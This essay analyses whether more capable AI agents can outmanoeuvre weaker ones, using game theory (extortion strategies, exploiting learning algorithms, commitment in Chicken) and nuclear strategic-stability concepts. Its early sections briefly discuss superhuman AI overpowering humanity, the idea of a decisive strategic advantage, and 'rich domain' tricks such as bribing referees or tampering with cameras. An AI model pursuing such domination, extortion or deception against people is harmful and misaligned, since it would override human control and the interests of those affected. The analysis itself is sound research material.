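# Strategic stability among unequal AI agents, and whether the more capable can outmanoeuvre the rest

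## The question and the game theory it needs

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps. A growing number of them meet other agents, human or artificial, with different goals, and some are better than others at achieving theirs. The study of strategic stability among unequal agents addresses two questions. The first is whether a more capable agent can reliably outmanoeuvre the rest, which means using better choices to obtain an outcome the others would have avoided had they chosen equally well. The second is whether agents of very different ability, or the companies and states behind them, can coexist without fighting. The tools come mostly from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The vocabulary for discussing peace comes from Cold War writing on nuclear weapons.

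Some people think the answer is fairly plain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, titled their chapter on such a conflict "We'd Lose", and its companion page, *Resources for Chapter 6* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "a dicey affair" to try to counter or contain such a system. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor holds, in an interview that the Carnegie Endowment summarises, that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they wield power in the world. Part of the distance between these views is a real disagreement about technology. Part of it, though, comes from running together three questions that can have different answers:

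1. Can a more capable agent guarantee itself some minimum, whatever the others do?
2. Can it take more than its share, at the others' expense?
3. Does a gap in capability make peace more stable or less?

An agent that can always walk away from a bad deal has a guaranteed minimum, but not the power to extract a good deal. An agent that takes the larger share of every deal may still avoid conflict with its counterparts, if fighting would leave them worse off than giving in.

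### Capability and the things that travel with it

Capability here means how well an agent predicts, plans and acts across tasks. In practice it comes with other advantages. The company with the best model often also has the most computing hardware, data and money, so if it wins, we learn little about which of these caused the win. We need to separate four of these other advantages from capability.

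Resources are the easiest advantage to distinguish from skill. A strong chess player who starts without a queen has lost material but no skill, and can lose to an amateur. Information is a little harder to distinguish. Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the term "bounded rationality" for the reasoning of limited agents, listed access to information and computational capacity as separate limits, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry. The entry also gives the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi. Everyone who knows what pi is has, in a sense, all the information there is about that digit, but only someone who can do the computation can use it. Conversely, a card player who glimpses an opponent's hand gains information but no better judgement.

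An agent can be faster without being more capable. In financial trading, a program that follows a one-line rule can react to a price long before an analyst who understands the market far better. The last of the four is the power to commit, which means binding oneself to a course of action before the other side chooses and in a way it can see. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of an oncoming car gains an advantage over that car's driver, and doing so requires no intelligence.

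### Payoffs, equilibria and guarantees

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number representing how much the player itself values the outcome, so an altruist's payoff rises when others do well. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy.

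In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Almost all the relevant interactions between AI systems or their developers are mixed-motive. A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do.

Matching pennies, a zero-sum game, shows that the strategy that guarantees a result against any opponent can differ from the one that wins more from a weak opponent. Two players each show a coin; one wins if the faces match, the other if they differ. A player who chooses by a fair toss breaks even on average against any opponent, however capable, provided the opponent cannot see the toss in time. But the same player also only breaks even on average against an opponent who always shows heads. To win more, it would have to stop tossing and act on a prediction of the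 opponent's choice, and an opponent could then exploit any predictable pattern in its own play.

The most famous mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists. Each player either cooperates or defects. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

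| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Defection also guarantees at least 1 against any opponent, and no strategy guarantees more, so in this game the equilibrium payoff equals the security level. In a single round between two players who both understand this, the more capable player has no advantage, because it can get 5 only if the weaker one cooperates.

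Repetition changes that. For the repeated game, New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* adds the condition, which it credits to Richard Dawkins, that twice the reward for cooperating must exceed the sum of the temptation and the sucker's payoff. These payoffs meet it, since 3 + 3 is more than 5 + 0, so two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

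Chicken has a different shape. Two drivers race toward each other and each can swerve or drive straight on.

| Chicken | Other swerves | Other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Drive straight** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has the same temptation as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the worst outcome is for both players to be aggressive, rather than to cooperate alone. Each driver's best response is the opposite of what the other does, which gives two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and gets 4 while the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each drives straight with probability 1/3 and averages about 2.67, and they crash one time in nine. The security level is 2, which either driver can guarantee by swerving.

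The two drivers are contesting which equilibrium they end up in, and the payoffs do not determine that. Superior foresight might help a driver, but it might not, because a driver who correctly predicts that the other will never swerve can do no better than swerve.

Neither table can represent one player being cleverer than the other. The entry on bounded rationality describes the textbook player as knowing all its options, foreseeing all their consequences and being able to solve any optimisation problem they pose. Two such players are equals by assumption. A modeller has to add any capability gap explicitly, for instance by limiting how many steps the weaker player can compute or how well it can model its opponent, and the choice of method can change the results.

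### Where skill stops paying

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that a program can list every possible game. Juul did this in *255,168 ways of playing Tic Tac Toe*, counting rotated boards as different. The first player wins 131,184 of the games, the second wins 77,904, and 46,080 end in a draw. More than four in five possible games therefore have a winner. But two players who make no mistakes always draw, so the loser made at least one mistake in every game that was won.

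This limits what skill can gain. Each player can guarantee at least a draw, which is their security level, and a bright child can learn how. *Cognitive uncontainability*, on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, points out that even a perfect player can only draw against that child. Extra skill can still win more games against people who blunder, but Scientific American's *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe* notes that a machine that wins as often as possible against beginners is harder to design than one that merely plays soundly, because its designer has to guess how a beginner is likely to play.

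In general, a more capable player benefits from its advantage by exploiting the other side's mistakes. If the weaker side already makes no mistakes that matter, the stronger side gains nothing by improving further. Nobody plays chess that well, so a stronger chess player can still gain a lot by improving.

A serious reply to this is that real situations offer far more options than a board does. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes "logical" chess, in which the rules of chess are the laws of physics and nothing exists beyond the board and the two players, from chess in the real world, where a player can also bribe the opponent, drug him or rearrange the pieces while he looks away. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds bribing the referees and tampering with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

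*Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to a given intelligence, to the extent that its possibilities are too many and too irregular for that intelligence to search out all the best strategies, and to the extent that its known rules do not allow firm limits on what someone could bring about. It ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than logical Go. On this view, a child who has mastered tic-tac-toe can guarantee a draw only if the opponent keeps to the game.

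The reply does show that a ceiling in the game doesn't imply a ceiling in the situation. It seems weaker as an argument that the more capable agent will win. The list of dirty tricks shows that extra options exist, but not that a given agent can find one that works and carry it out. The weaker side also has extra options, such as hiring a guard or refusing to play.

Limits on prediction may also constrain the more capable agent. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that even a very capable agent cannot forecast chaotic systems, in which tiny differences quickly grow into large ones. One commenter answered that skilled agents don't need to forecast chaos if they can avoid it, just as an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. That is a fair answer when the agent can choose its situation, but a rival may well want to force it back into a chaotic one.

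How high the ceilings are in practice is an empirical question. In an essay that presents AI as a "normal" technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting or persuasion. In effect, they claimed that trained humans are already near the ceiling in both. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, counts these among the predictions that events have already falsified or soon will.

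### What strategic stability means

The phrase "strategic stability" comes from nuclear strategy. It does not appear in the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences, but the historian David Holloway, cited in Russia in Global Affairs, finds its basic elements in the preamble: curbing the race in offensive arms and lowering the risk of nuclear war. The two governments first agreed on a use of the term in a joint statement in June 1990. According to PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), the statement linked it closely to first-strike stability, a narrower idea about what each side's forces are technically able to do.

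Writers on strategic stability often complain that the term has no agreed definition. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) probably offers the clearest one. It starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's insight that, in a crisis, the fear of being hit first can be a reason to hit first. Acton calls a crisis stable if neither side has or perceives a reason to use nuclear weapons out of fear that the other is about to. Over the longer term, arms-race stability means that neither side has reason to enlarge or improve its forces out of fear that the other would gain from striking first in a future crisis.

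His examples range from launching within minutes to building new weapons over years. In one, a weaker party reacts to a stronger one. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, and this seems to have been part of why he sent missiles to Cuba.

Strategic stability is an idea from nuclear strategy. Applied to agents in general, it means that no party gains by attacking first or by racing to overturn the balance. It isn't obvious that the idea suits unequal parties. Acton reports that much of the Chinese literature treats balance and symmetry as integral to strategic stability, and doubts for that reason that it applies directly to relations between China and the United States.

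But his own definition does not require equality, and neither does the ideal described in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. Under that ideal, neither side can destroy the other's nuclear forces by attacking first, and a victim could still hit back hard enough to make the attack senseless. A small surviving force would be enough. On that reading, a capability gap threatens stability when it lets the stronger side find a way to disarm the weaker one, or leads the weaker side to believe that the stronger has found one. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

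The stronger side may also not want stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* emphasizes that Schelling, the theorist of stable deterrence, nonetheless advised President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961 to plan for using nuclear weapons to raise the risk and so win a contest of nerve. Making war less likely is a different aim from getting one's way by threatening it, and an agent that is good at planning could pursue either.

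Strategic stability is different from the stability of a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an equilibrium, so two rivals in an arms race, each building weapons as fast as it can, may be in equilibrium. The two ideas can also differ in a crisis. Suppose the payoffs are as follows: each side gets 4 if both wait, 3 if it strikes while the other waits, 2 if both strike, and 0 if it waits while the other strikes. Both waiting is an equilibrium, because a side that strikes while the other waits gets 3 instead of 4.

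Let *p* be the probability that one side assigns to the other side waiting. Waiting is worth 4*p* to it and striking is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so it does better to strike when *p* is below 2/3. Suppose one side becomes better at surprise attack, and its payoff from striking first rises from 3 to 3.5. Its threshold then rises to 4/5. Both waiting is still an equilibrium, but less suspicion is now enough to make the stronger side attack, and the other side can work this out too.

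### What each kind of evidence can show

There are three kinds of evidence on unequal agents. The first is theorems and formal models, which hold with certainty wherever their assumptions do and can show that an advantage is possible or impossible in principle. But they can leave out important factors. Cold War analysts modelled first-strike incentives using the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles because they could measure those. As Acton notes, they could not measure emotion, bad advice or miscalculation. Yost (2011) concludes from what later came out about Soviet decision-making that advocates of such models overestimated their usefulness. Acton concedes most of the criticism but thinks it counts against particular models and not against the concept of strategic stability, which seems right. Models of a race between AI developers should likewise be checked for what they omit,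 but flaws in one model need not discredit the concept.

Controlled experiments with game programs and language models can vary capability while holding resources, information and the rules fixed, which history never does. They show how particular systems behave. But the experimenter normally also fixes the list of moves, so most experiments are closer to logical chess than to real competition. If the weaker agent does about as well as the stronger one, the reason may be that the game leaves little room for greater capability to help.

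Observing markets, developers and deployed agents has the opposite strengths. The options are open, the stakes are real, and agents sometimes do things that no experimenter would have included as an option. But different advantages again occur together, so when a firm with a better model, more hardware and faster market access beats its rivals, we cannot tell from the outcome alone how much capability contributed.

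## Repeated games between players of unequal reasoning power

In a single round, a player knows little about its opponent beyond what the payoffs imply. Over many rounds, a better reasoner can work out how its opponent chooses and adjust, which often gives it an advantage in zero-sum games. In mixed-motive games, however, theorems show that a player that always finds the best reply to its opponent's strategy can end up with the smaller share, even against an opponent that does no reasoning.

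### A small machine against an unlimited opponent

*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies repeated games between a player with unlimited reasoning power and one that must use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the current state and the opponent's last move determine the next state. Game theorists usually measure a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest automaton that can play it, as in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a Prisoner's Dilemma and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs two states.

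Their main theorem requires the automaton to be connected, meaning that the opponent can move it from any state to any other through some sequence of moves. Tit-for-tat is connected, but the "grim" strategy is not, because it cooperates only until the opponent's first defection and then defects forever. A player can recover from any mistake against a connected machine, but one who defects once against grim to see what happens will get at most 1 per round from then on, instead of 3.

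The stronger player cares only about its average payoff over an infinite game, which a finite number of bad rounds does not change. Together with connectedness, this lets it experiment without lowering that average.

One way for the stronger player to use that freedom is to start by assuming that the machine has at most ten states. There are finitely many such machines, so the player can list them all, along with every state each might now be in, and strike out those that would not have produced the moves so far. If two remaining candidates would react differently to some sequence of moves, the player plays that sequence, which eliminates at least one of them. Once all the remaining candidates would react alike, the player can predict the machine perfectly if the assumption is right, and it repeats the cycle of moves with the highest average payoff. After a very long time it tests again,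 assuming at most eleven states, then twelve, and so on. Eventually the assumed size is large enough and the predictions are always right. If each stretch of repeating the best cycle is long enough compared with the tests around it, the tests don't affect the player's long-run average payoff.

Learning the machine and then best responding to it is therefore a dominant strategy for the stronger player, because no other strategy would have earned it more against any connected machine.

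In matching pennies, each of the machine's states prescribes one face of the coin, so a player who has learned the machine knows the face in advance and wins every round. Gilboa and Samet show that in any repeated zero-sum game the stronger player can drive the machine's long-run payoff down to its security level, and that the machine need not be connected for this to hold. In matching pennies, this is because the stronger player can win from every state of the machine, so no early mistake can leave that player trapped in a bad state.

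The "security level" in the theorem is that of a player that cannot randomise. A player in matching pennies can normally protect itself by tossing a fair coin, but this kind of automaton cannot, so an opponent that predicts its moves can make it lose 1 every round. A one-state machine that did toss a fair coin would break even against the same unlimited opponent. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* also shows that dominance fails once the machine may use probabilities, by constructing one against which the stronger player has no optimal strategy, even in matching pennies.

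Unlimited reasoning is also an extreme assumption. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) studies zero-sum games in which both players use automata, one of which may be much larger than the other. As both automata grow, the value of the repeated game approaches that of a single round, even if the larger size is a polynomial function of the smaller, such as its cube. In matching pennies that value is zero, so the player with the larger automaton gains nothing in the limit. Presumably the weaker player is protected because it can pick its automaton at random, and the stronger player must then identify that automaton before exploiting it.

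Outside zero-sum games, Gilboa and Samet found that the weaker player can sometimes "blackmail" the stronger one. Suppose two players repeat the game of Chicken from the table above, and the weaker player uses a machine with a single state, in which it drives straight. The stronger player soon learns this and swerves forever, because swerving gets it 2 per round and driving straight gets it 0. The machine averages 4, the highest payoff in the table, while the stronger player gets only its security level. The weaker player can rely on this outcome because the stronger player's dominant strategy is to learn the machine and give way.

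The same trick works in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a five-state machine. The machine alternates between cooperating and defecting as long as the opponent cooperates every round. If the opponent ever defects, the machine defects until the opponent has cooperated three times in a row, then resumes alternating. An opponent that always cooperates gets 3 and 0 alternately, an average of 1.5. If it defects each time the machine cooperates, it gets 5 and then 0 for the three rounds it must cooperate, an average of 1.25. If it always defects, it averages 1. So the stronger player complies, and the machine averages 4.

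Weakness alone gives a player no advantage. A machine that always swerves in Chicken lets its opponent take the payoff of 4. The blackmail works because the machine makes a demand worth accepting and cannot back down. "Dominant" here means dominant against a given machine. A player with a reputation for refusing bad terms might face more generous machines, but it would have to forgo its best reply whenever an opponent tested that reputation.

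### Extortion with four probabilities

*Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player who remembers only the last round can enforce an unequal split. The player's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. For a long time before this, the best-known lesson of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma was that fairness works, because tit-for-tat did so well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980.

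Let *s*_X and *s*_Y be the long-run average payoffs of the two players, X and Y, and let *P* be the payoff from mutual defection. Press and Dyson found strategies for X that enforce

*s*_X − *P* = χ(*s*_Y − *P*)

whatever Y does. The number χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, X's gain over mutual defection is always three times Y's. With the payoffs used above (5, 3, 1 and 0), one strategy that enforces this is in the last column below.

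| Last round | Payoffs to X, Y | (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) | Probability that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 0, 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson's proof sets a determinant to zero, which gives "zero-determinant strategies" their name, but we can check this case by hand. After mutual cooperation, X's probability of cooperating falls from 1 to 22/26, a drop of 4/26. After X cooperates and Y defects, it drops by 13/26. After X defects and Y cooperates, it rises from 0 to 7/26, and after mutual defection it stays at 0. Each change equals the third-column entry divided by 26. Over a long game the rises and falls must cancel, because a probability cannot rise or fall forever. The third column must therefore also average zero whatever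 strategy Y plays, which is the relation above with χ = 3.

Y can still control how much there is to divide. If Y always defects, X soon defects permanently and both get 1. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven, and the averages are about 3.73 for X and 1.91 for Y. This is the best Y can do, and it gives X more than the 3 each player would get from mutual cooperation. There is a limit to how much X can demand, though, because as χ grows, X's best possible score approaches 13/3 but Y's falls to 1, and Y then has no reason to cooperate.

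Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory does not help a player whose opponent remembers only one round, because any strategy with a longer memory produces the same scores against that opponent as some strategy that also remembers one round. In a discussion on the website Edge, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), Press passes on the economist Drew Fudenberg's explanation that nothing physical carries over between rounds, so a player's only reason to consult the past is that its opponent does.

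Skill at optimising does not help Y either. Press and Dyson simulated games in which Y repeatedly made small changes to its strategy to raise its own score, while X kept to a fixed strategy with χ = 5. Y was doing the right thing at every step, given that X would not change. In all ten runs they plot, X still reached its maximum score of 3.94, which leaves Y with 1.59. They had no general proof that this always happens, but a larger number of runs ended the same way.

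If Y realises that X might change its strategy, Y can also refuse to give in. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Y can refuse by playing tit-for-tat, which holds the two long-run scores equal. Since X's strategy keeps X's gain at three times Y's, the scores can only be equal if both gains are zero. Compared with giving in, Y loses 0.91 per round and X loses 2.73. Young (2017), in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, finds that tit-for-tat is also an efficient defence when the players move in turn. But refusing only brings better terms if X notices and can respond. If X has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, Y loses 0.91 per round and gets nothing in return.

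Extortioners also do badly against each other. If each insists on several times the other's gain, both gains must be zero. In the Edge discussion, the game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak point out that this matters in an evolving population, where a successful strategy spreads and so increasingly meets copies of itself. In the same discussion, Dyson cites a tournament run by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, in which an extortionate strategy won many of its matches but had a low total score, while a generous one won few matches but had a high score. A strategy can outscore every opponent and still accumulate few points if most of them stop cooperating. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) reports that extortioners fail except in very small populations, and that selection replaces them with generous strategies.

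It is less settled whether extortion works on people. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every human they met but earned less than the generous co-players. Participants playing against extortioners withheld cooperation, which lowered their own payoffs but lowered the extortioners' payoffs more.

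Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) got the opposite result in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. Their preprint, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), suggests that participants in the earlier experiment may have had too little opportunity to learn. If so, people resemble Press and Dyson's adaptive opponent but learn more slowly. The published title weakens the preprint's "outperforms" to "can outperform", which fits the evidence better.

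Other experiments suggest that the result depends on what each side has to lose:

- D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people do try to extort, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down.
- In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had the power to replace a partner. The 13 of them who behaved as extortioners averaged 27.1 cents, against 22.1 for the 16 who did not. The extortioners' partners averaged 16.1 cents.
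- In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less than generous ones until the experimenters added a €10 bonus for outcompeting the co-player. Their co-players kept punishing them, at a cost to themselves, and the extortioners did not become more cooperative.

The replacement experiment is the clearest case of extortion paying, and the advantage there was power over the partner, not skill.

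A player can also do quite well without extorting others or submitting to extortion. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search through deterministic strategies that remember three rounds. A tiny fraction are "friendly rivals", which cooperate fully with their own kind and never let an opponent outscore them in the long run. One of these, CAPRI, can be described in plain language. This is consistent with Press and Dyson's result about memory, which concerns play against one given opponent with a short memory. A longer memory can still help against many different opponents.

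More recently, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* reports a reciprocal strategy with a two-round memory that does well both in pairs and in evolving populations. This result may not settle which strategy is best. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind. They also warn that researchers usually test a new strategy against a small and rather arbitrary set of others.

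### Playing against a learning algorithm

Many programs run a learning algorithm with a mathematical guarantee, rather than following a fixed rule or adjusting step by step towards a higher payoff as Press and Dyson's adaptive player does. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) examines how a player, called the optimiser, should play against such a learner over *T* rounds.

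The guarantee concerns regret. Let *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ be the moves of the optimiser and the learner in round *t*, and let *u* be the learner's payoff. Then

regret = max over *b* of Σₜ [*u*(*a*ₜ, *b*) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)].

The learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the single best fixed action in every round, taking the optimiser's moves as given. A no-regret algorithm keeps expected regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, so expected regret per round shrinks towards zero.

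Swap regret is a stricter measure. Take all the rounds in which the learner played some action, and ask whether a different action would have done better in just those rounds. Do this for each action and add up the improvements. Formally, a function π assigns a replacement to each action, and

swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [*u*(*a*ₜ, π(*b*ₜ)) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)].

We also need the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing first to a strategy, possibly a random one, to which the other player then best responds. In Chicken it is 4, because a driver who commits to going straight makes the other swerve.

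Deng and colleagues prove that the optimiser can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, without knowing which algorithm the learner runs. The optimiser plays its commitment strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is the learner's only best reply. Any other reply then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can choose one in only a vanishing share of rounds. The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some alternative matches or beats whatever the optimiser does.

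In repeated Chicken, the optimiser drives straight every time. The learner gets 0 if it also drives straight and 2 if it swerves, so it soon swerves almost every time. The optimiser averages nearly 4 and the learner about 2. Play is the same in Gilboa and Samet's example, except that there the player who always drives straight is a one-state machine rather than the more sophisticated player. In both cases, the player that adapts gets about 2.

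In zero-sum games, the learner fares better than the deterministic machine. Deng and colleagues show that in a constant-sum game the optimiser can get no more than its Stackelberg value, which is zero in matching pennies. The learner avoids the machine's losses because a no-regret algorithm has to randomise. A predictable player could lose every round of matching pennies, while playing one of the two faces throughout would have at least broken even, so its regret would be at least 1 per round.

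This guarantee has a drawback in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting yields at least 1 more than cooperating in each round, so every cooperative move adds at least 1 to the learner's regret, and a no-regret learner must defect almost always. Nobody can extort such a learner, but against the χ = 3 extortioner it gets 1 per round, whereas a player that gave in would get 1.91. The learner does worse because regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, which ignores how the opponent would have reacted to different play.

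The optimiser can sometimes get more than its Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues prove this for mean-based algorithms, which nearly always play whichever action would have earned the most in total so far. Several popular no-regret algorithms, including Multiplicative Weights, are mean-based. Their example has the following payoffs, with the optimiser's first and 0.02 standing in for a small positive number.

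| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants the bottom right cell, but it cannot reach it by committing to a strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimiser gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

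Now suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the best record. In the first half the learner settles on Left, and the optimiser gets about 0. By then, playing Left in every round would have earned the learner 10, Middle −500 and Right 0. When the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round and falls behind Right after about ten rounds. Middle is now the best reply and gains 1 per round, but it starts so far behind that it only catches up at the very end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 490 rounds, and the optimiser gets 2 in each of them, which brings its average over the whole game to nearly 1 per round.

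The learner has no regret in this example, because it earned about 0 and no single action would have earned more. But playing Middle in the 490 rounds when it played Right would have earned it 490 more, so its swap regret is large. A learner with vanishing swap regret concedes no more than the Stackelberg value in any game of this kind. The same is true of a no-regret learner with only two actions, as in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the no-regret and no-swap-regret guarantees are then equivalent.

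Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to convert a no-regret algorithm efficiently into one with no swap regret, so the defence is available. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that it is also necessary, because for any learner whose swap regret does not vanish, there is some game in which an optimiser can get substantially more than its Stackelberg value. However, the proof uses a strange game in which the optimiser has 2^*N* actions if the learner has *N*, so a learner with ten actions faces an optimiser with 1,024. It is not clear how often realistic games give the optimiser so many more actions than the learner.

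*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) confirms that no-swap-regret learners cannot be manipulated in finite games where everyone knows the payoffs, but gives an example in which the optimiser's extra gain fades very slowly. It also notes, citing work from 2025, that protection requires stronger conditions when players have private information or when each round is a sequence of moves. Negotiations usually involve both, so the guarantee is weaker there, although that is probably where a weaker party would most want it.

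However, an optimiser can do worse when it faces more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a simple game in which an optimiser facing two no-regret learners gets less than its Stackelberg value. The learners' choices can become correlated without their intending it, as if they were following a shared signal, and the optimiser can only count on the value it would get under the worst such correlation.

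### What the theorems assume

All of these results concern long-run averages, which can take a very long time to reach. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine for the Prisoner's Dilemma that works like a combination lock. It defects until the opponent has played one particular sequence of cooperations and defections, after which the opponent can exploit it. A machine with *n* states can require a sequence of *n* − 1 moves. Whatever search the stronger player uses, some machine of that size will keep defecting for 2^(*n*−1) rounds. With 31 states that is over a billion rounds, or 34 years at one round per second. In matching pennies, a correct prediction wins the same amount whichever face the machine shows, so no sequence of moves unlocks a higher payoff, and Fortnow and Whang give a strategy that learns to win in a polynomial number of rounds.

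In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, the standard argument is that rational players defect throughout. Limits on reasoning can make cooperation possible. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that if one player's machine is not too large relative to the length of the game, equilibrium payoffs in long games can come close to any feasible pair that gives each player at least its individually rational level. These pairs include the payoffs from steady cooperation, so having a less capable player can make peace easier in this setting, but they also include very unequal splits.

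The theorems also rely on mistakes being reversible. Gilboa and Samet's dominance result excludes machines that punish forever. Fortnow and Whang readmit these "vengeful" machines by allowing a grace period and judging the stronger player only against strategies that made the same opening moves. By that standard, a player that provokes grim into permanent defection and then responds as well as it can has played optimally. This is a sensible way to repair the mathematics, but the player may still have lost most of the available payoff. Press and Dyson's extortioner and Deng and colleagues' optimiser avoid the problem because neither has to experiment. The extortioner enforces its payoff relation whatever Y does, and the optimiser can approach its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. None of these theorems covers a game in which losing one round can eliminate a player.

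The stronger player's success against an automaton also depends on seeing every move and on the opponent being simple enough to identify. Fortnow and Whang show that if the weaker player can instead run any polynomial-time program, then in the Prisoner's Dilemma it can choose one against which no computer program ever comes close to optimal play, even with a grace period. The optimiser in Deng and colleagues' theorem doesn't need to identify the learner's algorithm, but it must know the learner's payoffs to predict what the learner will do.

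A player facing extortion may also have trouble recognising it. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that the definition of an extortionate strategy requires a precise algebraic relationship between probabilities, but an opponent sees only moves. The χ = 3 extortioner chooses at random after every outcome except mutual defection, so its opponent would need many rounds to estimate the four probabilities.

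Perhaps the most important assumption in each theorem is that one side follows a fixed plan or a known kind of algorithm and the other adapts to it. But an unlimited player could also enter a one-state machine in Chicken, and if both sides did so they would crash in every round and get 0. The mathematics doesn't require the less capable side to be the fixed one. A player can take the fixed role by handing its decisions to something or someone that won't give way, and people seem drawn to this. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups elected representatives to a game in which everyone was at risk if total contributions missed a target. Voters favoured candidates who contributed less than their share and got the other representatives to make up the difference.

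## Commitment between agents that can predict each other

Schelling pointed out that a human bargainer who visibly gives up options can get a better deal than one who keeps them, which also explains why the machine that always drives straight does so well in Chicken. A union negotiator who has sworn to resign rather than accept less than a 5 per cent pay rise will find it hard to settle for 4. An employer who knows this, and would rather pay 5 than face a strike, has a reason to offer 5.

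A commitment only works if the other player notices it. Suppose Ann and Ben play Chicken once, with the payoffs used above, and Ann can lock her steering wheel before they start. If she does, Ben notices with probability *q*, in which case he swerves and Ann gets 4. If he doesn't notice, he plays the mixed equilibrium, driving straight one time in three, and Ann averages 2.67, the same as without the lock. The lock therefore gains Ann 1.33*q* on average, so it helps her more when Ben is more observant.

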